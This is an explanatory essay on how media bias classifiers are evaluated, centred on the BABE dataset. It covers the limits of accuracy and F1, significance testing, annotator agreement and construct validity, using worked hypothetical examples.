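# Why accuracy and F1 give a limited picture of media bias classifiers, and how decomposed test suites could help

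## Media bias and the classifiers built to detect it

Media bias is news coverage that favours one side through its choice of words, facts or stories. Researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with text, build classifiers that label news sentences "biased" or "neutral". They usually judge a classifier by a single number, accuracy or an F1 score, which summarises how well its labels match the ones people gave to the same sentences.

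In *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (2022, first published in the proceedings of a 2021 conference), Spinde, Plank and colleagues introduced BABE (Bias Annotations By Experts), a standard dataset of 3,700 labelled news sentences. In the discussion section, they argue that accuracy and F1 "provide a limited perspective into a model's predictive power" when the target is a complex construct like media bias. A construct is an abstract property that researchers can measure only through a definition and some observable signs. They suggest splitting bias detection into several sub-tasks in the manner of CheckList, a 2020 method for testing the behaviour of language models. The split would also show how a system performs on different types of bias, such as bias by context, by linguistics and by overall reporting.

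The paper makes this argument in only four sentences and does not test it experimentally. *An Interdisciplinary Approach for the Automated Detection and Visualization of Media Bias* (Spinde, 2021), the first author's doctoral research plan, repeats the passage almost word for word. It also commits the project to a non-binary test of its final classifier, using test data that also covers related concepts such as hate speech and sentiment, as well as each annotator's personal background.

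Neither text makes clear whether a sub-task is a type of bias, such as leaving out a relevant fact, or a classifier behaviour, such as giving the same answer when one politician's name replaces another's. The mention of CheckList suggests behaviours, while the three examples suggest types. The difference matters because scoring each type requires data labelled by type, and testing behaviour requires sentences written or altered for the purpose.

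### Types of media bias

Researchers do not agree on a definition of media bias. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (Spinde, Hinterreiter et al., 2023) reviewed the computer science literature from 2019 to 2022 and found that researchers often used different names for similar concepts. It describes media bias as slanted coverage or other biased content, intended or not. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) defines it as the conscious or unconscious tendency to report a story in a way that supports a pre-existing narrative. Some scholars insist that bias must be intentional, but Menzner and Leidner argue that most biased reporting comes from assumptions the writer has never examined. Only the broader definition is workable for automatic detection, because a classifier receives a text and has no access to the writer's motives.

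The table illustrates the main types of media bias with one invented story about a city council's vote on bus fares. A neutral report might read, "The council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to raise bus fares by 20 cents."

| Type | Meaning | Invented example | What a judge must see to notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic bias | Bias carried by word choice or sentence structure; "lexical bias" is the part carried by individual words | "The council rammed through another punishing fare hike on Tuesday." | The sentence |
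| Informational bias | Facts that are tangential, speculative or selected so as to sway the reader, even in neutral wording | "The mayor, who proposed the increase, returned last week from a holiday in Portugal." | The sentence and usually the article around it |
| Text-level context bias | Bias that arises from how an article combines, weights or leaves out statements | "Fares will rise by 20 cents in May," in an article that omits the free travel for children agreed in the same vote | The whole article, and the facts it omits |
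| Reporting-level bias | Bias in which events and sources an outlet chooses to cover | Nine stories headed "Bus fares to rise" and none headed "Auditors question road budget" | The outlet's output over weeks |
| Framing | Presenting an issue so that some of its aspects stand out and suggest a particular reading | "The increase will cost a daily commuter $100 a year." / "The increase will keep four night routes running." | Often two accounts side by side |

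Linguistic bias is the easiest of these to show with real examples. Spinde's finished doctoral thesis, *Automated Detection of Media Bias* (2025), compares three headlines about the arrival of refugees in Germany. The first welcomes them to the country, the second reports flatly that refugees are being distributed across it, and the third reads "Islam invades Germany". A reader can see the slant from the third headline alone. Bias is harder to see in the sentence about the holiday in Portugal, because every word is neutral and the fact may be true. The problem is that the sentence appears in a story about bus fares.

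The types of bias overlap. In the 2023 taxonomy, informational bias is a sub-type of text-level context bias, alongside omission. The taxonomy also includes cognitive bias in readers, such as choosing only articles that fit their views, which no classifier could detect from a sentence of news text.

The term "framing" causes the most confusion. The taxonomy uses "framing bias" for loaded words (one-sided terms and intensifiers) and classes it as linguistic bias. It lists "framing effects", which are closer to the sense in the table, among related concepts outside its main categories. Menzner and Leidner use "Framing" for a family of sentence-level techniques, of which word choice was the most common in their sample of 155 biased sentences. A classifier's score "on framing" might therefore measure how well it handles adjectives or how well it handles an article's whole angle.

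Menzner and Leidner had a similar problem when they first worked with the nine bias types of a 2023 benchmark. They could not tell whether a euphemism was linguistic bias or text-level context bias, because both definitions refer to words. The taxonomy has this difficulty too, since it places "phrasing bias", the use of inflammatory words, under text-level context. Anyone reporting a score for each type has to settle such cases first. Menzner and Leidner's solution is a list of 38 types, each identifiable from a sentence or a short continuous passage. The list is far more specific, but it excludes bias by overall reporting and much of the bias by context, two of the three examples in the 2021 claim.

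### How a classifier learns and how researchers score it

Most current classifiers start from a pre-trained language model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which has already learned numerical representations of words in context from large amounts of unlabelled text. Researchers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of labelled sentences.

Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh (2025), in *To Bias or Not to Bias*, describe a typical design. The language model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, the vector h. A matrix of learned weights, W, converts h into one score for "biased" and one for "neutral", and the softmax function converts the two scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The class with the higher probability is the answer. Training adjusts the weights so as to make this quantity, the cross-entropy loss, as small as possible:

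L = −(1/N) Σ [ yᵢ log ŷᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − ŷᵢ) ]

Here N is the number of training sentences, yᵢ is 1 if sentence i is labeled "biased" and 0 if it is labeled "neutral", and ŷᵢ is the model's probability that the sentence is biased. A sentence labeled "biased" adds about 0.11 to the sum if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, but about 2.30 if the model gives it a probability of 0.1, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

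The label is the only information about bias in this formula. A sentence biased by a loaded adjective and one biased by a planted aside are both labeled y = 1. The loss falls by the same amount whether the model relies on the adjective or on something else in the sentence that correlates with the label.

A model can fit quirks of its training sentences, so researchers score it on a held-out test set of labelled sentences not used in training. With a small dataset, they often use five-fold cross-validation. They divide the sentences into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, repeat until each part has been the test set once, and average the five scores.

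A classifier can flag neutral sentences as biased or miss biased ones. Ghosh and colleagues give an example of each error from DA-RoBERTa, an earlier model that other researchers had fine-tuned on BABE. It flagged a neutral sentence reporting that the politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had embraced the term "Democratic socialism". It also missed the bias in a sentence that praised a political action with phrases like "greatest achievements".

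Which mistake matters more depends on the user. False alarms would soon put readers off a tool like Menzner and Leidner's BiasScanner, a browser add-on that highlights biased sentences. For an editor doing newsroom quality control, a use that *HierBias* (2026) proposes, missing a loaded sentence is the more serious error. *Does Welsh media need a review?* (2026) uses the model from Ghosh and colleagues to measure slant in Nation.Cymru's political reporting. Researchers doing this kind of work can tolerate scattered errors far better than errors that fall mostly on one party.

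### BABE, the running case

BABE shows how much a single score can leave unspecified. Its 3,700 sentences come from articles that 14 US news outlets published between January 2017 and June 2020 on 12 controversial topics. Spinde and colleagues used a published media bias chart to choose outlets from the left, centre and right, searched for articles by keyword and then picked sentences by hand. They took 1,700 sentences from an earlier dataset, MBIC, and added 2,000. Because they deliberately sought out biased sentences, the share labelled "biased", about 49%, is not an estimate of how common bias is in the news.

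The annotators were master's students with at least six months of experience in the subject. They worked from detailed guidelines and, for their first three weeks, met weekly to discuss their decisions. For each sentence they marked the words or phrases that induced bias, then labelled the sentence as biased or not, and finally judged whether it was factual, opinionated or mixed. Eight annotators labelled the 1,700 older sentences, and five of them also labelled the 2,000 new ones. The work cost roughly €10,000.

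A majority vote decided each label. The full set uses five votes per sentence, so a three-to-two split produces the same label as a unanimous vote. Such splits must be fairly common, because the annotators agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The scores from 2021 are averages over five folds of about 740 sentences each. An older kind of classifier, using hand-made features such as dictionaries of opinion words, reached an F1 of 0.569. Five pre-trained language models fine-tuned on BABE scored between 0.760 and 0.799.

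The best result, 0.804, came from a BERT model with an extra round of training on about 129,000 headlines. Spinde and colleagues labelled these headlines by outlet rather than individually, treating those from partisan outlets as biased and those from outlets with high journalistic standards as neutral, a technique called distant supervision. The gain was small. BERT without the extra round scored 0.789 and plain RoBERTa 0.799, with standard errors between 0.011 and 0.014. These figures give little reason to call the best model better than plain RoBERTa.

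The paper is slightly unclear about how it averages F1. The abstract and results give a macro F1, the unweighted mean of the two classes' F1 scores, while the method description mentions a weighted average. The choice makes little difference here because the two classes are almost equal in size.

Much more depends on what the annotators were asked to look for. BABE covers only bias by word choice, and it uses single sentences because this kind of bias rarely depends on anything outside the sentence. This design is reasonable for a dataset about wording, but it means that the F1 of 0.804 measures performance on only one part of media bias, even if F1 summarizes that performance well. The fare story's aside about Portugal contains no loaded word, so annotators following this procedure would probably have called it neutral, and a classifier that agreed with them would have been scored as correct.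 The missing sentence about free travel for children could not appear in the dataset. Spinde later wrote in the thesis that what outlets report, where they report it and what they omit is likely just as important.

The restriction also limits what BABE can contribute to the remedy in the 2021 claim. Its word-level annotations could help researchers examine vocabulary more closely, but comparing bias by wording, by context and by overall reporting requires other data.

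Scores on BABE have risen since. *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection* (Fahs, Berjawi and Khatoun, 2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.85 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa on one held-out split, and Ghosh and colleagues had earlier reported 0.926 with five-fold cross-validation. The two figures are hard to compare because the test set-up alone can change a score by a couple of points. DA-RoBERTa scored 0.814 in its original paper and 0.836 when Ghosh and colleagues re-ran it under their own procedure.

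Fahs and colleagues also ran their BABE-trained models on BASIL, a dataset of 300 news articles with labels for both lexical and informational bias. Every model lost between 15 and 21 percentage points, and RoBERTa fell from 0.85 to 0.70. Informational bias may explain only part of the drop, because BASIL also covers different events and the researchers had to convert its labels from marked passages to whole sentences. They conclude that a BABE score is a poor guide to how well a model detects bias under another dataset's definition. They did not sort the models' errors by kind, partly because BABE has no labels for the type of bias.

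## What accuracy and F1 calculate and what they leave out

The scores quoted so far are all calculated from four counts. With "biased" as the positive class, a true positive (TP) is a biased sentence that the classifier flags, and a false negative (FN) is a biased sentence that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a neutral sentence that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a neutral sentence that it does not flag. A sentence counts as biased or neutral according to its reference label, usually the annotators' majority vote, which is assumed to be correct. The two-by-two table of these counts is the confusion matrix.

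### The formulas

| Metric | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | Share of all sentences that get the right label |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged sentences that are biased |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of biased sentences that the classifier flags |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| Macro F1 | (F1 for "biased" + F1 for "neutral") / 2 | Both classes count equally |
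| Weighted F1 | Share biased × F1 for "biased" + share neutral × F1 for "neutral" | The larger class counts more |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | Correlation between answers and labels: 1 is perfect, 0 is chance level |

The F1 for "neutral" is 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN). The ordinary F1 leaves out true negatives, which can produce odd results. In *MABPD*, Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a later release of BABE, without training them on any of its labels. The release has 4,121 sentences, 55.8% of them biased. In the simplest version, a single model judged each sentence, with an accuracy of 0.711 and an F1 of 0.676. A program that flagged every sentence as biased would have an accuracy of only 0.56, but its F1 would be 0.72, higher than the language model's.

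The choice between versions of F1 can also change which system ranks first. In the full MABPD system, three agents examine each sentence separately and settle disagreements through a structured debate. On a 1,000-sentence test portion of BABE, the same output gave an F1 of 0.847 for the biased class and a macro F1 of 0.834. Joshi and colleagues compared this with the 0.841 reported for MAGPIE, a 2024 model pre-trained on 59 bias-related tasks. They checked MAGPIE's source code and found that 0.841 was a macro F1, which put their system 0.7 points behind. If they had used their biased-class F1 instead, their system would have appeared to be ahead.

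Even "macro F1" is ambiguous. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) describes a second formula with the same name, which averages precision and recall over the classes and then takes the harmonic mean. Their results can differ by as much as 0.5. Only 23.8% of 42 papers describing shared tasks at SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing competitions, gave a formula for their metric.

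Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend MCC because it is high only when a classifier does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix. A program that flags everything gets an MCC of 0 by convention.

### Two classifiers with the same score

These formulas don't account for why a sentence is biased or why a classifier mislabeled it. A hypothetical test set of 1,000 sentences shows how much this can matter.

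| Sentences | Number | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, with loaded wording | 400 | 380 | 320 |
| Biased only by context | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Neutral and plain | 400 | 20 | 80 |
| Neutral, quoting someone's loaded words | 100 | 80 | 20 |

Classifier A has 380 + 20 = 400 true positives and 20 + 80 = 100 false positives. Classifier B has 320 + 80 = 400 true positives and 80 + 20 = 100 false positives. Each therefore misses 100 biased sentences and correctly labels 400 neutral ones, so accuracy is 800/1,000 = 0.80 for both. Precision and recall are both 400/500 = 0.80, so F1 is 0.80. Macro and weighted F1 are also 0.80 because the two classes are the same size and have the same number of errors. MCC is (400 × 400 − 100 × 100) / 500² = 0.60 for both.

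Yet A mainly detects loaded words. It flags 95% of the sentences that use them in the writer's own voice, 80% of those that only quote them, and just 20% of the sentences biased by context. B classifies 80% of the sentences in every group correctly. A would be nearly useless to an editor who wanted to know whether an article was slanted by its choice of facts.

Now suppose the test set has 100 loaded and 400 contextual sentences, with the neutral ones unchanged. At the same rates, A catches 95 + 80 = 175 of the 500 biased sentences and misses 325. Its F1 is 350 / (350 + 100 + 325), or about 0.45, and its accuracy is 0.575. B still catches 80 + 320 = 400, so its F1 stays at 0.80.

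If w is the share of biased sentences that have loaded wording, A's recall is 0.20 + 0.75w, while B's is always 0.80. In a test set limited to wording, like BABE, w would be close to 1, so A's F1 would be about 0.88 and A would look clearly better. Either classifier can score higher, or they can tie, depending on which biased sentences are in the test set.

Real errors have some structure of this kind. The full MABPD system made 288 false positives and 341 false negatives on the 4,121 sentences. The false positives were mainly factual reports about partisan events, and disaster or crime stories whose emotional vocabulary came with the subject. Joshi and colleagues sorted 100 of the false negatives by hand and attributed 46 to omission, 32 to the selection of sources and 22 to subtle framing. This split is hard to take at face value, since it is not obvious how anyone recognises an omission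 from a single sentence, but F1 would be the same whatever the split was.

### Base rates and the cost of errors

BABE was designed so that about half its sentences are biased, but the share in ordinary news may be far smaller. Suppose B is run on 1,000 sentences, of which 100 are biased. With a recall of 0.80 and false alarms on 20% of neutral sentences, it flags 80 biased sentences and 180 neutral ones. Its accuracy is still 0.80, lower than the 0.90 of a program that never flags anything. Precision falls to 80/260, or 0.31, and F1 falls to 0.44, but weighted F1 rises to 0.83 because the neutral class now dominates the average.

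F1 also gives false alarms and misses the same weight in its denominator, though users rarely would. On the full dataset, the single-agent version of MABPD made 136 false alarms and 1,057 misses. The debate system made 152 more false alarms and 716 fewer misses, or about 4.7 fewer misses for each extra false alarm, and its F1 was 18.6 points higher. The single-agent version is still better, despite its lower F1, for anyone to whom a false alarm does more harm than 4.7 misses.

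An editor would prefer the debate version because misses are the more serious error in editing. *AutoJourn* (2026) describes a tool for that kind of use. It is a news-writing system in which bias-detector, the model from Ghosh and colleagues, highlights suspect passages in machine-written articles.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proposes judging classifiers by expected regret, which measures how much worse a model's decisions are on average than those of the best possible decision rule, given how bad each type of error is. Most researchers use other metrics. The paper's review of 2024 papers found that accuracy was the most common metric at both ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, with a share above 50% at each. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score, the average squared gap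 between predicted probability and outcome, and fewer than 5% used log loss.

Those two measures assess the probability behind a model's yes-or-no answer. This is useful if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the sentences given a probability of 0.7 are in fact biased. A user can then set the threshold according to how harmful each kind of error is, and flag a sentence only when its probability exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. If a false alarm is 4.7 times as harmful as a miss, the threshold is 0.82 instead of the usual 0.50.

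### When F1 and d′ disagree

Because F1 depends on the threshold, it mixes two things: how well a judge can tell biased from neutral text, and how readily the judge calls something biased. Psychologists separate them with a measure from signal-detection theory called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is recall, the false-alarm rate is FP / (FP + TN), and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. Suppose a reader with a d′ of 1 is given a text of 1,000 words, 200 of them biased. If the reader is cautious and marks 25% of the biased words, they will also mark about 5% of the neutral ones, for an F1 of 0.35. If the same reader marks 50% of the biased words, the false-alarm rate rises to about 16% and F1 rises to 0.47, even though the reader is no better at telling biased words from neutral ones.

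Something like this may have happened in an experiment from July 2026. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (Hinterreiter, 2026) compared six visual aids for readers with a control condition. The 214 participants, all from the United States, first read nine short news statements about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, each with the aid assigned to their group. Then, without any aid, they had to click on the biased words in six statements about abortion, and the researchers compared their clicks with expert annotations.

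The two aids that stood out were Bias Highlights, which marked the biased words in the text, and the Bias Gauge, which showed the share of words that were biased and whether that share was low, medium or high.

| Group | Mean F1 | Mean d′ | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.427 | 0.957 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Bias Gauge | 0.526 | 1.203 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Bias Highlights | 0.510 | 1.276 | 0.37 | 0.82 |

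The gauge group had the highest F1, while the highlights group had the highest d′. In models that adjusted for factors such as politics and age, both aids raised F1 significantly, by 0.067, but only the highlights raised d′ significantly. Hinterreiter suggests that people learned from the gauge how much to mark, which brought their answers closer to the experts' without clearly improving their ability to tell which words were biased.

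The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The gauge group's average d′ was also higher than the control group's, and with about 30 people per group, a real gain could easily have missed significance. Still, someone choosing an aid by F1 could have picked a different one from someone choosing by d′. A classifier's F1 can likewise rise when its developers change only the threshold.

### Sampling error and McNemar's test

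A test set is also a sample, and another sample of the same kind would give a slightly different score. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n sentences is √[p(1 − p)/n]. *HierBias*, which adds the surrounding sentences to the classifier's input, used an 80/10/10 split of BABE's 3,700 sentences, which left 370 for testing. At an accuracy of 0.80, the standard error is √(0.16/370) = 0.021, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 4 percentage points either way. The margin for the difference between two classifiers tested on separate samples of this size would be nearly 6 points.

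Most published gains on BABE are smaller than that. They are not all meaningless, because researchers usually test both classifiers on the same sentences. A sentence that both get right, or both get wrong, carries no information about which is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the disagreements. If b is the number of sentences that only the first classifier gets right and c the number that only the second gets right, the statistic is

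χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that across 40 pairs of language models on a public leaderboard, the paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer items than the standard unpaired formula.

HierBias has an F1 of 0.853, and its paper reports this as significantly higher than bias-detector's 0.831 by McNemar's test. If accuracy differed by about as much as F1, HierBias got roughly eight more of the 370 sentences right. That lead would be significant at the 0.05 level only if the two models disagreed on no more than 16 sentences, for example 12 against 4, which gives χ² = 64/16 = 4.0. An exact version of the test, which is safer with so few disagreements, gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the same split.

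Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) explain in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that when a small test set leaves power low, most real improvements go unnoticed. Those that reach significance tend to be overestimated, because they do so only when the sample happens to exaggerate the difference. By Kotawala's formula, two classifiers that disagree on 10% of sentences must differ by about 4.6 points for a 370-sentence test to have 80% power. Pooling the test folds from all 3,700 sentences lowers this to about 1.5 points.

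McNemar's test compares two models' shares of correct answers, so a significant result is not direct evidence of a gain in F1. The result also applies only to the two trained models compared, although retraining a model with another random seed can change its score. Ghosh and colleagues partly addressed this with a second test, the 5×2 cross-validation t-test, which repeats a two-fold split five times.

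The test also does not measure whether the labels capture media bias, which Kotawala treats as a separate question from sample size. It shows no difference between A and B, because both get 800 sentences right. The number of sentences that only A gets right therefore equals the number that only B gets right, and χ² is 0. On the 100 contextual sentences alone, where A is right 20 times and B 80 times, χ² would be at least 36.

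### BABE scores since 2022

Given these margins, progress on BABE looks less steady than a list of record scores suggests. In *A Domain-adaptive Pre-training Approach for Language Bias Detection in News*, Krieger, Spinde and colleagues (2022) further trained RoBERTa on about 180,000 pairs of Wikipedia sentences, each a biased original and its neutral rewrite, before fine-tuning it on BABE. The result, DA-RoBERTa, scored 1.5 points higher than plain RoBERTa, and the same training raised BART's score by 0.8 points. McNemar's test gave p-values of 0.049 and 0.057 respectively, just either side of the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

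| System | Year | Source | How tested on BABE | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA-RoBERTa | 2022 | Krieger and colleagues | Five folds of 3,700 sentences | 0.814 |
| bias-detector | 2025 | Ghosh and colleagues | Five folds of about 4,120 sentences | 0.926 |
| HierBias | 2026 | *HierBias* | One split, 370 test sentences | 0.853 |
| MABPD | 2026 | Joshi and colleagues | One split, 1,000 test sentences | 0.834 |
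| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 2026 | Fahs and colleagues | One split, 740 test sentences | 0.85 |

Bias-detector's score is the exception. Sampling error cannot account for its lead over DA-RoBERTa in the 2025 comparison, where χ² averaged 43 per fold. But bias-detector is RoBERTa fine-tuned on BABE, and other researchers who trained the same model on the same data got quite different results: 0.763 as a baseline in the HierBias paper, 0.799 in 2021 and 0.85 in the latest work. Including bias-detector's, the scores for this one type of model span 16 points, more than the gap between the best and worst systems in the table.

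Differences in settings and test sentences probably explain some of this. Leakage, where a model is tested on sentences it was trained on, may also contribute. Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned their published model on the full dataset, and they do not specify whether they trained a new one for each fold. If they did not, their score of 0.926 partly reflects memorization. The HierBias paper's 0.831 is closer to other published results, and 0.80 to 0.85 seems a better estimate of what current systems achieve on BABE.

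Even with a clean split, the test sentences come from the same outlets, topics and annotators as the training sentences. Some also come from the same articles, since the 1,700 older sentences came from only 1,000 articles. A classifier can therefore raise its score by using a spurious cue, a surface feature such as a politician's name that predicts the label in the data but doesn't make a text biased. If sentences about one politician are biased more often than others in the training folds, they probably are in the test fold too. The developers have no reason to suspect that the model relies on this cue until they test the model on other news.

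### The case for a single number

Researchers still need aggregate metrics, including during training. Fahs and colleagues stopped training when macro F1 on a validation set stopped improving, and kept the version with the best score. To choose a version using a dozen separate scores, they would have had to decide how to weigh them, which would again produce a single number. Opitz accepts that collapsing a confusion matrix loses information, but points out that researchers need some metric to rank classifiers. They also needed a common metric to notice that the results for RoBERTa on BABE disagree.

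A pooled score also weights each kind of sentence by how often it occurs in the test set. This weighting is right if the test set is a fair sample of the sentences a tool will be used on. Accuracy is then the chance that the next label will be correct, and a rare type of bias should count for little. The case for this weighting is weaker with a hand-picked set like BABE, but the fault lies in the sample, not the metric.

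Some evidence suggests that models' rankings change less than their scores when the data changes. When Fahs and colleagues moved their four fine-tuned models from BABE to BASIL, the scores fell sharply, but RoBERTa stayed first and DeBERTa-v3 last, with BERT and DistilBERT almost level in between. This evidence is limited because it comes from only four models, each trained once. Rankings can also change with the metric on a single dataset. Opitz re-examined a 2017 SemEval contest on the sentiment of tweets, which officially ranked systems by macro recall, the average of the recalls for each class. The fifth-placed system had the highest accuracy of the top eight and performed more evenly across the three classes than the joint winners.

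Several of these limits are easy to address. Reporting recall for each class shows whether a classifier performs poorly on one of them. Opitz also shows how to estimate precision on news with a different base rate, by multiplying recall by the expected share of biased sentences and dividing by the share of sentences that the classifier flags. For B in the one-in-ten example, this gives 0.80 × 0.10 / 0.26 = 0.31, as before. MCC exposes the program that flags everything, but it also depends on the base rate, and B's MCC falls from 0.60 to 0.41 in that example. Calibrated probabilities let users decide how heavily to weigh each type of error.

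These repairs address differences between the two classes, but A's weakness is a difference between kinds of biased sentences. Its recall drops from 0.80 to 0.35 when contextual sentences replace loaded ones, so a projection from the old recall would be badly wrong. Its probabilities could be well calibrated over the whole test set and still be far too low for sentences biased by context. A and B have identical counts, so no metric calculated from those four counts can distinguish them.

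Scoring each type of bias separately would distinguish the classifiers, but those scores are much noisier. If a tenth of the sentences in a 370-sentence test set were biased only by context, the score for that type would be based on 37 sentences. At 80% correct, its 95% margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way.

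## Whether the labels measure media bias

A classifier can have a high F1 without being good at detecting media bias if the reference labels capture only part of media bias, or something that merely tends to occur with it. Whether the labels measure media bias is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where a questionnaire score for shyness can't be checked against a person's true level of shyness. There is no master list of biased sentences either, so the evidence has to be indirect. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of evidence, of which content, convergent and discriminant validity matter most here.

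A test has content validity if it represents all the important aspects of the construct. BABE covers word choice well but doesn't cover omission. *Do You Think It's Biased?* (Spinde, Kreuter and colleagues, 2021) gives an idea of how broad the construct is. The study reduced 824 questions from earlier research on how people perceive texts to 48, then had 663 Americans each answer all 48 about one of 190 news articles. The questions covered the cause, existence, direction, strength and influence of bias, whereas a yes-or-no label on a sentence records only its existence. Of the 48 questions, 21 proved suitable for measuring perceived bias.

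Convergent validity means that different measures of the same construct agree. *A Multidimensional Dataset Based on Crowdsourcing for Analyzing and Detecting News Bias* (Färber, Burkard and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 2,057 sentences from 90 articles about the Ukraine crisis. Crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay) rated each sentence for overall bias and for three supposed aspects of it: hidden assumptions, subjectivity, and how favourably it presented the Russian, Ukrainian and Western governments. Only the ratings of how the governments were presented correlated with expert labels for the articles. The lack of correlation for hidden assumptions and subjectivity could mean that they have little to do with bias, or that crowdworkers cannot recognise them reliably.

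A measure has discriminant validity if it does not track some other construct just as well. A report on an earthquake can be negative in tone without being slanted, so bias labels that just followed negative tone would fail this test. Researchers could also test BABE's bias labels against its opinion labels. The annotators called 49.3% of sentences biased and only 23.4% opinionated, so at least half of the biased sentences were not plain opinion. But opinionated and mixed sentences together make up 50.6%, close to the biased share, so the annotators may still have been mostly detecting the presence of opinion. Only a cross-tabulation of the two sets of labels would settle this.

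### How far annotators agree

Labels are also a poor measure of anything if the people assigning them cannot agree. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement that researchers observe with the disagreement they would expect by chance:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

For yes-or-no labels, D_o is the share of annotator pairs who gave the same sentence different labels. D_e is the share that would differ if someone shuffled all the labels among the sentences. When half the labels are "biased", D_e is about 0.50. An alpha of 0.40 then means that D_o is about 0.30, so two randomly chosen annotators agree on about 70% of sentences, compared with 50% by chance. A negative alpha means more disagreement than chance would produce.

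BABE's agreement is high for this field, as the figures below show. One comes from *MBIC* (Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues, 2021), in which ten crowdworkers labelled each of the 1,700 sentences that BABE later reused. Two come from recent papers on other kinds of text. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026), five people judged single facts. The paper also cites the near-zero figures that Lim and colleagues obtained in 2020. In *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025), three researchers labelled the direction of bias in texts about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

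| Dataset | Annotators | What they labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Sentences | Fleiss' kappa −0.11 to 0.00 |
| Färber and colleagues | Five crowdworkers per sentence | Sentences, with the article shown | Alpha −0.05 |
| MBIC | Ten crowdworkers per sentence | Single sentences | Fleiss' kappa 0.21 |
| BABE, first 1,700 sentences | Eight trained students | Single sentences | Alpha 0.39 |
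| BABE, all 3,700 sentences | Five trained students | Single sentences | Alpha 0.40 |
| *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* | Five per fact | Single facts | Free-marginal kappa 0.46 |
| Hinterreiter's study of visual aids | Three researchers, before discussion | Words | Alpha 0.47 |
| *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* | Three researchers | Direction of political bias | Cohen's kappa 0.65–0.68 |

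The kappas also correct for chance in different ways, so small differences between rows mean little. Social scientists commonly require an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. None of these alphas meets that standard.

The cleanest comparison is between MBIC and the first 1,700 sentences of BABE, because the sentences and the basic questions were the same. Agreement almost doubled with trained annotators, from 0.21 in MBIC. The MBIC paper reports that figure as Fleiss' kappa and the BABE paper's table lists it as Krippendorff's alpha, but the two are nearly equal with this many ratings. However, the students also had longer guidelines and weekly discussions, and Spinde and colleagues discarded the work of one annotator who could not explain their decisions. Some of the gain may come from selecting people who already saw bias in a similar way.

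The crowdworkers' disagreement had causes other than carelessness. In MBIC, workers with similar political views agreed with one another more, especially liberals, even though the instructions told everyone to leave personal preferences aside. In the Ukraine data, Färber and colleagues found that workers from non-Western countries tended to mark more bias than Western workers did.

The choice of annotators also changed the labels. A majority of MBIC's crowdworkers called 59.9% of the 1,700 sentences biased, while a majority of BABE's students did so for only 43.9%. At least 272 sentences therefore lost the label "biased" when the annotators changed. If a classifier reproduced the students' labels perfectly, with ties counted as "not biased", its recall against the crowd's labels would be at most 746/1,018, or 0.73. Its F1 for the biased class would be at most 0.85, even if the crowd agreed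 with every sentence it flagged. Most of the best published scores on BABE are no higher than 0.85.

### What a majority vote hides

The soft label, the share of annotators who chose "biased", is an alternative to the majority label. *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a dataset for detecting sarcasm in Yoruba, provides both. When two of the three annotators label a text sarcastic, its majority label is 1 and its soft label is 0.67.

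A hypothetical set of 200 sentences with five votes each shows what the majority label leaves out. If half of the votes are for "biased", the set has the same alpha as BABE, 0.40.

| Split of the five votes | Sentences | Soft label | Pairs of annotators who disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 75 | 1 or 0 | 0 of 10 |
| 4–1 | 75 | 0.8 or 0.2 | 4 of 10 |
| 3–2 | 50 | 0.6 or 0.4 | 6 of 10 |

Suppose two classifiers, C and D, each get 30 sentences wrong, which gives both an accuracy of 0.85. All of C's errors are on sentences where the five annotators split 3–2, and all of D's are on unanimous ones, so two annotators agree with C on each of its errors and none agree with D on any of its errors. Over the whole set, an annotator picked at random would agree with C 79.5% of the time and with D only 67.5% of the time. Accuracy and F1 miss this difference because they count an error the same way whether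 or not any annotator agreed with it.

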